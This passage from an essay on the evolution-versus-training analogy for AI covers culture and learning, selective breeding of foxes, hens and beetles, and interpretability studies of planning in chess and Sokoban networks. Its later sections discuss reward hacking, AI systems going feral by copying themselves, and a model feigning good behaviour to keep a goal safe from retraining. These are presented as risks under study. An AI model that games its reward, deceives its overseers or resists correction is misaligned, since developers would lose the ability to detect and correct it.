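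His argument is stronger for training than for what happens afterwards. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening another chat and checking whether the model has retained it. GPT-4 had not, whereas a person would have. What such a model learns in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, much as what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Kulveit concludes that AI systems learn very inefficiently compared with what is possible, which would leave room for a jump in their capabilities.

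Public figures give a rough idea of how much room there is for models to learn from their use. Google said in May 2025 that its products were processing 480 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a month. Meta had trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion. Google's models were therefore processing about as much text every day as Llama 3 was trained on, and nearly 400 times as much in a year. The useful part would be much smaller, since people often ask similar questions and a model can process text without learning anything new from it. This supports Pope's view that AI has no hidden factor of a billion, but a model that learned from even a small part of its use could still improve considerably.

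Training has also become more like a two-level process since Pope wrote. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, so a model may write thousands of words between one update of its weights and the next. A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether this made evolution a better comparison. Another replied that developers can train a model on its reasoning, while selection cannot copy an animal's experiences into its genome. A model also starts each chain of reasoning with everything it has learned, including what it knows about human values. Because of these differences, a much smaller share of what was learned is lost when a chain of reasoning ends than when an animal dies.

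### How little anyone knows about the transition

Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what caused the human jump, and Kulveit doubts that anyone does. Animals also pass on information without genes. Parents teach their young, mothers affect their offspring through hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit reports that these make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, and argues that they would let a young monkey copy much behaviour. If animals could already pass on so much, it is odd that they had not used such a large advantage.

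A commenter answered that none of these channels can carry general knowledge about the world. The commenter thought progress took off when language let people transmit new knowledge faster than death destroyed it. Kulveit replied that language is the kind of invention that could arrive suddenly, since it is more like a piece of code than an increase in quantity.

Another cause he suggests is that ideas began to spread on their own. Suppose each person who knows a technique teaches it to an average of 0.9 others. After 50 rounds of teaching, the number of people learning it falls to about 0.5% of the starting number. If the average is 1.1 instead, the number grows to about 117 times the starting number. A small improvement in teaching can therefore determine whether a technique dies out or spreads everywhere. If this explanation is right, the brain could have improved smoothly, as Pope believes,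 and still have set off a sudden change.

Present-day humans are also a poor guide to how the change began. Humans have lived with culture for thousands of generations, and selection has adapted them to it. Children's unusual ability to learn from adults may therefore be more a result of culture than a cause of it.

It is also unclear when the jump took place. Another commenter on Kulveit's essay pointed out that hominids made stone tools 2.5 million years ago and that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000. The commenter thought early *Homo sapiens* was only moderately more capable than other hominids, and that farming was a better candidate for the turning point. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which is hard to explain by a single lucky change in the brain. Someone using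 this history to predict how quickly AI will change could get an answer in centuries or in hundreds of thousands of years, depending on which date they treat as the beginning.

### Whether human history is evidence at all

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to Pope's stronger claim that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he imagines a different history, in which civilisation grew steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argues that this would surely have made a sharp left turn in AI seem less likely, so the actual history must make it seem at least somewhat more likely.

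Pope replied that human history is evidence of a general tendency towards sudden jumps only if it would have been surprising without one. He thinks the human jump was almost certain anyway, because learning was lost at death until culture let people pass it on.

The disagreement is about two probabilities. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that powerful learning systems generally go through sudden jumps. The human case then changes this estimate by an amount that depends on how likely it was with and without such a tendency:

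| Chance of the human jump if there is a general tendency | Chance if there is none | Estimate after seeing the human jump |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

The last row is Pope's position. Kulveit's doubts make it hard to defend, because we can't be certain the jump would have happened anyway if we are unsure what caused it. But culture is plausible enough as an explanation to rule out anything like the first row. Human history is therefore some evidence for sudden jumps in general, though probably not much, and it is a single case.

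Mowshowitz also questions Pope's three conditions. He argues that an inner learner would be just as dangerous if it arose by accident, and that it would need only enough optimisation to outdo the outer process where it mattered, not a billion times more. Pope replies that he listed what it would take to repeat the human jump for the same reasons, not every way training could go wrong. Read that way, the conditions are reasonable, but they leave open whether AI might jump for other reasons.

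### Learning that continues without people

In 2025, Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. But he thought Pope's account of culture mostly covered generating and passing on ideas, which is only one of three ingredients of progress. People also select the ideas that seem true or useful, and build further ideas on the ones they keep. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data.

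AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess in a similar way. It played millions of games against itself and after four hours of training had overtaken Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time. It could learn this way because the rules of chess determine who has won. Software can check formal proofs just as reliably, but people built most of mathematics without it. No equivalent exists for law, economics or military strategy, and in those fields people rely heavily on a sense of which ideas fit together.

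Pope has described how a model might do the same. It produces many answers, scores them and trains on the best, then repeats. This works as long as the model or some outside test can separate good answers from bad ones. He expects that in most fields the scores will eventually diverge from real quality, and the model will then stop improving. Byrnes is less inclined to see this as a firm limit, because people's judgement improves as they work on a subject, even when nobody can tell them the right answers.

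Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the transition to AI systems that keep learning in this open-ended way. He distinguishes it from building larger models and from using AI to design better ones. People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, and nobody has given humanity a new set of training data since. In January 2025, he thought released models had not begun this transition to any significant degree. They could build on their own ideas within one context (the text in front of the model), but they did not permanently correct what they had learned. He guessed that the transition would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

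This prediction is more useful than the original because it specifies an ability that observers can look for. It also avoids Pope's main objection, since it depends on what human learning does and not on how evolution produced that learning.

### Fast progress and failing alignment

A model that learned continually might improve quickly without becoming misaligned. Pope expects it to stay aligned if AI systems speed up AI research. He lists eight alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capabilities, such as better ways to balance a model's size against its training data. He expects none of the 88 pairs of a technique and an advance to clash catastrophically. Some would need ordinary engineering work, and methods that depend on a model's internal structure might have to change with it. He proposes testing this by choosing a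 pair at random and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective.

Mowshowitz objected that these techniques had worked only on models of roughly similar ability, while the worry is about much more capable ones. Pope answered that he was claiming only that AI-driven research would not cause misalignment by itself. His test would support that claim, but it could not show what happens when a model has options that no earlier model had.

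Byrnes is concerned about those options. Like the humans in his story of the demigod Ev, a model that learns continually would keep moving outside the conditions its developers tested it in. Optimists reply that people can often say what they want without knowing how to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one, so a model could learn people's preferences about things that neither it nor they can yet do. Byrnes accepts that this would help if the model's motivation were robust, but doubts that the motivation would necessarily survive repeated changes in how the model understood the world.

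Human abilities grew for a long time before people's behavior departed from fitness. Yudkowsky dates the human takeoff from about 50,000 years ago and notes that people's behavior still served fitness when farming began, some 40,000 years later. Farming then increased the population enormously, and birth rates fell substantially only in the past two or three centuries. If the analogy holds, a model could stay aligned over a long period while becoming much more capable, and its developers still could not conclude that it would remain aligned.

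Mowshowitz suggests why the departure came late. Selection limits cultures that discourage having children. Celibate religious orders, for example, had to recruit outsiders to survive. When culture changed slowly, this kept most people's customs compatible with reproduction, but customs now change within a lifetime, too fast for selection to correct them. On this view, the danger depends on how fast a system changes compared with whatever corrects it. Even slow progress would be dangerous if nobody corrected the model, and fast progress might be manageable if developers could detect and correct problems just as fast.

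### AI that contributes to AI research

Pope thinks AI progress could still accelerate sharply in two ways. AI systems could take over AI research, with the sharpest change coming around when they start contributing more than people do. They could also seek out new training data that makes them more capable. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, because neither would release a learning process many thousands of times faster than the one before. He also thinks developers would have time to experiment. The second route worries him more, because most of a model's values come from its data, and training models on the output of earlier models could have unpredictable long-term effects.

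Mowshowitz doubts that the first route would be so gentle. If an AI could do a human researcher's job, many copies of it could run at computer speed, which might make research many times faster. He notes that farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries and the information age for decades, so a transition that took a few years would fit the pattern. But he chose these periods in hindsight, and the pattern alone is no reason to expect the next one to be shorter.

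Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is an early example of the first route. It uses Gemini language models to propose changes to computer programs, tests the changed programs automatically and builds on the best ones. DeepMind reported that it had made one important part of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve has all three of Byrnes's ingredients, but it can select good ideas only where a computer can score them, and people decide which problems it works on. A 1% saving is also far too small to start a cycle of accelerating improvement. If each new model made the same saving, it would take about 69 rounds to halve the training time.

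DeepMind measured that gain itself, but a faster program is fairly easy to verify. Claims about researchers' productivity are less reliable. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. The slowdown applies only to the tools of early 2025 and to that kind of work. The programmers' misjudgement is a reason to be careful with any AI developer's own estimate of how much AI speeds up its research.

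Some of the ways models retain information between tasks resemble culture more than others. Since 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT has been able to save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. These notes are more like a diary than a culture, because they help with one user and do not spread to others. Training one model on another's output resembles culture more closely. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions by its R1 model, to teach smaller models to reason. Like children at school, the smaller models gained abilities that would have been much harder for them to discover alone. But DeepSeek's researchers chose which model to learn from, which examples to use and which models to train, whereas nobody outside human culture makes such choices for it. Ideas in human culture can also spread whether or not they help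 the people who hold them to leave descendants.

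## Selective breeding of dogs, foxes, hens and beetles

Several critics of the analogy compare AI developers to breeders because developers choose what to reward and can stop a training run they dislike. Breeders similarly decide which animals reproduce and can choose differently the next season. By contrast, nobody chose inclusive genetic fitness as a target for humans or supervised the spread of human culture.

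### The argument for breeding as the closer comparison

In a 2022 list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, mainly because people can deliberately shape training. He imagined a programme that bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He thought the people it produced would quite likely stay friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. He tentatively concluded that if the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully at every stage, it might not break down until far beyond present human abilities.

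An online essay written in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares training a model to selective breeding. Breeders control an animal's surroundings as well as the selection criterion, and developers likewise choose a model's training text and tasks. Dogs became good at living in the homes and on the farms people gave them, not at spreading their genes in every possible environment. The essay argues that a model similarly learns behaviour that worked in its training tasks and need not acquire the goal of getting reward everywhere. On this view, criticising people for not maximising their fitness is like criticising a model for not maximising its reward.

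The essay also argues that breeding is, in one respect, a better analogy for training than a human lifetime is. A person's inborn rewards are fixed, and some encourage cruelty, since humiliating someone can feel good. Breeders can select traits that would never have survived in the wild, such as the size of a teacup dog. Developers could similarly reward a model for behaving better than people do.

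The author warns that a superintelligent dog might love its owners and still replace humanity with owners who would play with it more. The author also sees two differences between breeding and training that favour training. Breeders must wait for useful variants to turn up, whereas gradient descent calculates how to change each weight. And a dog's genome contains no concept of a good companion, while a language model can describe a good companion in detail, though it may not act on that description. The author still concludes that no analogy can replace experiments on the models themselves.

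Unlike natural selection, breeding has a counterpart to outer alignment, because a breeder wants a result and has to find a way to measure it. The experiments below test what happens when that measure doesn't match what the breeder wants.

### Foxes that accept a hand

In the late 1950s, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) reports that he started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. He bred from the foxes that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into the cage.

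In 1999, Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the fox experiment from the start and later ran it, published an account of its first 40 years. Her team usually let no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. They gave their top grade to foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups received that grade. The share rose to 35% by the twentieth generation and to between 70% and 80% by 1999.

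Trut estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how the foxes reacted to people. This is enough to explain rapid change. If reactions follow a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the tamest 20% of females average 1.40. The two sexes contribute equally to the next generation, so its average moves by

$$R = h^2 S = 0.35 \times \frac{2.06 + 1.40}{2} \approx 0.6$$

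standard deviations, where h² is the heritable share and S is the parents' average advantage. If the heritable variation lasted, ten generations would move the average by six standard deviations, probably beyond any fox in the original herd, without a single new mutation. A small herd loses variation over time, so the real change was probably smaller.

Belyaev selected foxes for tameness, and they became tamer. In the popular version of the story, ten generations of this selection also gave wild foxes floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. Many researchers took this as proof of a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that appear together when people tame a species.

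Lord and colleagues trace the foxes to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had bred them for fur since the 1880s. The farmers selected for unusual coats, including white markings, and people in the trade associated docility with fertility. In 1928 a promoter of the industry sent 65 pairs to Russia. Researchers tested mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, from 24 of the experiment's foxes and linked all of them to Canadian stock. White patches and the occasional floppy ear had already appeared on the Canadian farms, so selection for tameness in Russia did not create them.

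It might still have made them more common. These are the frequencies that Lord and colleagues collected from earlier work on the Russian foxes:

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The differences in white patches and curled tails are large, but tameness may not have caused them. Lord and colleagues found no evidence that the tamer foxes within the selected line were more likely to have these traits. Both groups descended from few animals, so chance alone could have made a trait common in one and rare in the other. Foxes also raise their tails when excited, so some of the curled tails may only have shown excitement. The experimenters knew which traits Belyaev hoped to see, and this may have unconsciously influenced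 which foxes they chose. Developers who ask people to rate a model's answers run a similar risk, since raters may reward a confident tone along with accuracy.

Trut disputes the critique, according to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, although she accepts that a minority of the fur-farm foxes, under 10%, were not very fearful or aggressive. That minority would have given Belyaev enough variation to select from, and a fox that tolerates people is still much less tame than one that begs for attention. A published comment, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that Lord and colleagues' criteria are too restrictive and exclude traits that nearly all domesticated animals share. This second dispute is about the side effects, and neither side denies that the foxes became tamer.

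Belyaev had less success with wild river otters. Few of them bred in captivity, and he gave up. His method could only increase tameness in animals that already had some and would breed there.

### How much breed says about a dog

Dogs are the essay's main evidence. It reports that they have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and smaller adrenal glands than wolves, and that seeing human faces triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the breeds that do attack were bred for aggression.

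It is less clear that deliberate breeding produced this friendliness. Lord and colleagues point out that some of the strongest signs of selection in dogs are in genes for digesting starch, which suggests adaptation to human food. Wolves that could tolerate people and eat their scraps may have thrived long before people bred them deliberately. Natural selection, in surroundings that people had changed, would then have produced early dogs, and they would be little evidence of what a breeder can achieve by choosing a criterion.

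People created modern dog breeds through deliberate selection. In *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (2022), Kathleen Morrill and colleagues surveyed the owners of more than 18,000 dogs, about half of them purebred, and sequenced the DNA of 2,155. Breed explained only about 9% of the differences in behaviour between individual dogs. If scores on a trait have a standard deviation of 10 points, knowing a dog's breed reduces the typical error in guessing its score from 10 points to about 9.5. Breed was a better predictor of how readily a dog follows commands, but was almost useless for predicting how easily a dog is provoked.

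Most of the behavioural traits were more than 25% heritable, so breeders could have changed them further. But most modern breeds are less than 200 years old, and their breeders have mainly selected for appearance. The low figure therefore reflects what breeders selected for more than what they could have achieved. It also does not measure how far dogs in general differ from wolves, because a trait that every dog has cannot explain differences between dogs.

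Behaviour has changed quickly when breeders have selected for it. Lord and colleagues cite a study in which selection for nervousness changed dogs' behaviour within three generations. Breeders who selected for looks have also usually succeeded, but sometimes at the expense of the animal's health. Pugs and bulldogs, for example, struggle to breathe because breeders selected for flat faces. The dogs meet the breed standard, but that standard describes a face and was a poor proxy for a healthy, attractive pet.

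### Hens chosen by the cage

Egg farmers want productive cages, and the obvious way to get them is to breed from the best layers. This can fail because hens kept together peck one another, sometimes to death. In the 1960s the geneticist Bruce Griffing worked out how to include such effects in the theory of breeding. If a gene changes its carrier's own output by d and that of each cagemate by s, one carrier changes the output of a cage of n hens by

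$$d + (n-1)s$$

Suppose a gene makes a hen lay 10 more eggs a year but also makes her so aggressive that each of her eight cagemates lays 5 fewer. A breeder who tests each hen alone would see a gain of 10 eggs, and a breeder who picks the best hen in each cage would see her lay 15 more than each cagemate. Both would end up breeding aggressive hens. The cage as a whole lays 30 fewer eggs, so only a breeder who compared whole cages would reject the gene.

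Breeders tested hens separately because nobody could tell which hen in a shared cage had laid a given egg, according to an article on David Sloan Wilson's website.

William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, avoided the problem by housing the daughters of each cock together and keeping or rejecting them as a group. His experiment, described in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, began in 1982. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of that gain came from hens surviving longer, for an average of 348 days of the year instead of 169, but the survivors also laid more often.

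Retellings of Muir's experiment often include a second selected line. According to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, he bred one line from the most productive cages and, for comparison, another from the most productive hen in each cage. His own summary mentions only the group-selected line and the unselected control. The control hens lived alone, so they can't be used to measure how much of the fall in mortality came from better conditions in the shared cages rather than from breeding.

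In a companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) compared three stocks of hens with untrimmed beaks, housed both in single cages and in cages of 12: the group-selected line after seven generations, the unselected stock it came from, and a commercial strain. In related work on the same stocks, they found that pecking in the shared cages killed far more of the commercial hens than of the group-selected ones. This is not a clean test of the two selection methods, because the commercial strain had different ancestors as well as a different history of selection. The unselected stock is a cleaner comparison because the group-selected line descended from it.

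Muir got the trait he wanted because he measured it in the conditions where the hens would live. Individual laying is a proxy for a cage's total output, but a hen that lays well can still lower that total by harming her cagemates. Developers face the same choice of what to measure when they train AI agents that will work together. An agent may score well individually by using up resources that other agents need, and developers would not see this from its individual score.

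### Beetles that ate their young

Selecting by group does not always produce gentler animals. In 1976 the biologist Michael Wade published an experiment on selection between whole populations of flour beetles. Every 37 days he counted the adults in each population. In one treatment he founded new populations from the largest ones, in another from the smallest, and in a control series he did not select between populations.

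The treatments diverged within three or four generations, and at times their populations differed from the controls by more than 200%. Further tests showed that several traits had changed, including fertility, development time, body weight and cannibalism. Flour beetles eat eggs and young of their own species, and the beetles from the small populations ate more of them.

Yudkowsky retold the experiment in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007). Some biologists had expected selection between groups to produce animals that held back from breeding when food was short. Wade's beetles instead kept their numbers down by eating one another's offspring. Yudkowsky argued that people who try to predict what selection will produce tend to imagine solutions they would like.

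Wade wanted to know whether selection between groups could work, and his experiment showed that it could. Someone who wanted small, peaceful populations would have got the right numbers, but through unwanted cannibalism. Machine-learning researchers call the equivalent reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score in a way its designers did not intend. This could happen without the beetles planning or having a goal of keeping the population small, because cannibalism already varied among them and lowered the count.

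The control populations also shrank, from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds, although Wade had not selected them for size. Beetles that ate others' young may have done better than their neighbours, so selection within each population could have favoured the same behaviour as Wade's choice of small groups. If so, this unwanted solution was especially easy to reach, and someone who had studied how beetles compete might have predicted it.

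### Domesticated and feral AI

Breeding also bears on Hendrycks's separate claim that AI systems will undergo natural selection and become selfish. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet his three conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal success. But dogs also meet them, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that follow only if nobody is choosing which individuals reproduce.

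Biologists often call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. People decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Developers also foresee some effects of a change, make large jumps in design and borrow ideas from rivals, which makes the process less like Darwinian evolution.

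Something can be domesticated in this sense and still be dangerous. An army that selects the most lethal AI weapons controls their reproduction completely, just as breeders of fighting dogs do. Selection can also cause harm that nobody intends, as when breeders choose the best individual layers and get hens that kill one another. Boudry and Friederich consider whether market competition could produce dangerous AI that no company wanted. They conclude that ruthless competition need not favour selfishness, since buyers and developers still choose what survives.

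They agree with Hendrycks that if that control ended, selection could favour the AI systems best at surviving. These systems would have gone feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. They also describe a third possibility, in which capable AI systems deliberately plan their own successors. People would no longer control the process, and its results would depend on the goals of those systems.

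### What breeders have never had to face

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered the breeding argument with an example from natural selection. Tigers look bright orange to people, but their prey has trouble telling orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see but did not act on how visible they are to people. On this view, developers will likewise shape a model only in the respects they test. In other respects they have less to rely on than dog breeders do, because a neural network starts with random weights. A breeder starts with a dog, so even strange-looking puppies will have a dog's brain and needs.

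Another commenter replied that developers have a different advantage, because they can show a network billions of examples of what they want, whereas nobody could breed a dog to speak English. Training also tends to find simple solutions that fit the examples, so behaviour outside the tests is not arbitrary. The two agreed that a model could still generalise badly if developers chose the wrong examples. Belyaev judged each fox by a single reaction to a person's hand, so he had far less information about each animal than a developer can collect about a model, but much less could go wrong.

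No animal in these experiments was more capable than its breeder. Belyaev could recognise a frightened fox, and Muir could count dead hens. Christiano's imagined programme keeps this advantage by putting the smartest friendly humans in charge at each stage, but it works only while they can judge the next generation. Tame foxes have never gained the power to change their environment as humans did by inventing farming and refrigeration. Their tameness has not been tested by a change in conditions like the one that separated the human taste for sugar from nutrition.

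No animal has understood what its breeder was selecting for, either. A fox that knew about the hand test could have sat still for the hand and bitten people later. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system would already have to be selfish to hide its motives in this way, so appealing to such deception is circular if it is meant to explain where selfishness comes from. They add that natural selection could build up selfishness only over many generations, giving developers chances to notice it and select against it.

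This works as a reply to Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selection making AI selfish, but it is weaker against the fear behind the original analogy. A model with a goal that further training might remove would have a reason to behave well if it understood that doing so would protect the goal, even if it had no inborn drive to survive or copy itself. A fox that wanted only to get back to the forest would have had the same reason to sit still.

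## Small trained networks that plan, learn or pursue the wrong goal

Researchers can list every connection in a trained network, change one, and rerun the network on the same input, which nobody can do with a fox's brain. Small networks are the easiest to study this way, and researchers can use them to directly test two predictions drawn from the analogy, that training sometimes produces a system that searches and that a trained system may pursue something other than the base objective.

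### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program in which a neural network suggests moves and a hand-written search explores where they lead. The network plays well even without the search, with a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network relies on a huge collection of rules about good patterns of pieces or has learned to look ahead.

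The network is a transformer, like most language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each layer updates a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores information about a future move on the square where the piece will land. They collected 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the numbers for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

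They tested this in three steps:

1. They changed one detail of the board, such as removing a piece, so that the network's preferred move changed but the weaker network hardly reacted.
2. They ran the network on both boards and recorded its internal numbers.
3. They ran it on the original board again, but in one layer they replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered board.

Making this replacement in layer 10, on the square where the third move would land, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, making the replacement on the most influential other square lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

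Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a part of the network that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting only that link to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal numbers as input, to identify where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

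These results are good evidence of look-ahead, but an optimiser also has to compare options, and Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play at a time. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 positions with two roughly equal continuations. Disrupting the third move of one continuation often made the network more likely to begin the other, as one would expect if it compares them. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves.

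The same work gives some reason to doubt that the network plans. The head that Jenner and colleagues had found responded most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and it mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. A general search would not need separate mechanisms for different kinds of position. Cruz could not say whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

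Even when the look-ahead works, it does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the winning move ranked first in an earlier layer but the network finally chose a different one. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead worked much as usual. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead.

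Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They altered the network's internal numbers so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They also checked whether training had favoured the wrong move. Leela's developers train the network to predict how often the full program's search will explore each move. On these puzzles, that search spent 93% of its visits on the winning move, so the base objective would have favoured that move. The preference for safety probably worked well in the positions that came up in training and carried over to rare ones where it did not.

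The network therefore resembles the rats whose lever-pressing was partly goal-directed and partly habitual. Someone who found the look-ahead and assumed it controlled the output would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of puzzles. Leela is also a favorable case for testing whether training produces search, because its developers trained it to imitate the results of a search.

### Planning in a box-pushing game

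The puzzle game Sokoban provides a stricter test. The player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving it a planner or a model of the game's rules. It rivalled programs that had both, and it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a similar agent and could predict its actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal state. They found that training encouraged the agent to sometimes walk in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

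These results suggest planning, but complicated heuristics might also explain them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for the plan itself in an agent of this design. They guessed that the network stores, for each square, whether the agent will push a box off it and in which direction. They trained a probe to recover this from the 32 numbers the network keeps for each square. The probe was too simple to solve the puzzle on its own, and it did far better than a probe that used only the board.

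When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network kept computing, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed course after reaching a dead end. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the routes more accurately predicted what it later did.

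They then altered the plan in levels they had built with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern that the probe had learned to classify as "never" to the numbers for squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for the long route's direction to the numbers for the square where that route began. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar size.

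| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | Same, random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The learned patterns worked consistently, but the random ones gave very uneven results between runs. The agent had to finish the level by the route the researchers had chosen, not just make one wrong turn.

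Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of the method in the weights of a similar agent. Some of the network's internal grids each stand for one direction of movement, and a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will later leave the square in that direction. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. It puts high numbers next to boxes and targets, as the beginnings of routes.
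2. Its weights extend each route one square at a time, and turn a corner when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of the 59 grids that held routes, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 grids reduced it by only 10.5%. When they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the agent could solve a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained on 10-by-10 boards. Such a precise change would probably not have worked if they had misunderstood the agent's method.

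They conclude that mesa-optimisers that act in an environment do exist. In the network, an obstacle far along a route can remove that route before the agent moves, and the stronger of two routes wins. This amounts to comparing options by their predicted results, although a sceptic could object that the network never lists complete plans and scores them, and that water poured into a maze also finds the way out. Hubinger and colleagues' definition fits this agent better than it fits the rat, because nobody has found the search in the rat. Hubinger and colleagues had expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, but Guez and colleagues published this design that same year.

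The agent's objective also differs slightly from the base objective. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so it favours short solutions, but the numbers along a route do not record its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because shorter routes tend to connect a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The analogy would predict such a proxy, but this one is harmless because the agent still puts the boxes on the targets.

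The network's internal grids have the same layout as the board, which may make planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an environment less suited to planning.

### Transformers that learn from their input

A language model can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the model's layers carry out steps of gradient descent on those examples.

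Suppose that a prompt contains N pairs of an input x and an output y, followed by a new input whose output the model has to predict. One way to make the prediction is to fit a line y = Wx to the pairs by gradient descent on the squared error. If W starts at zero and the step size is η, then after one step the prediction for the new input is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

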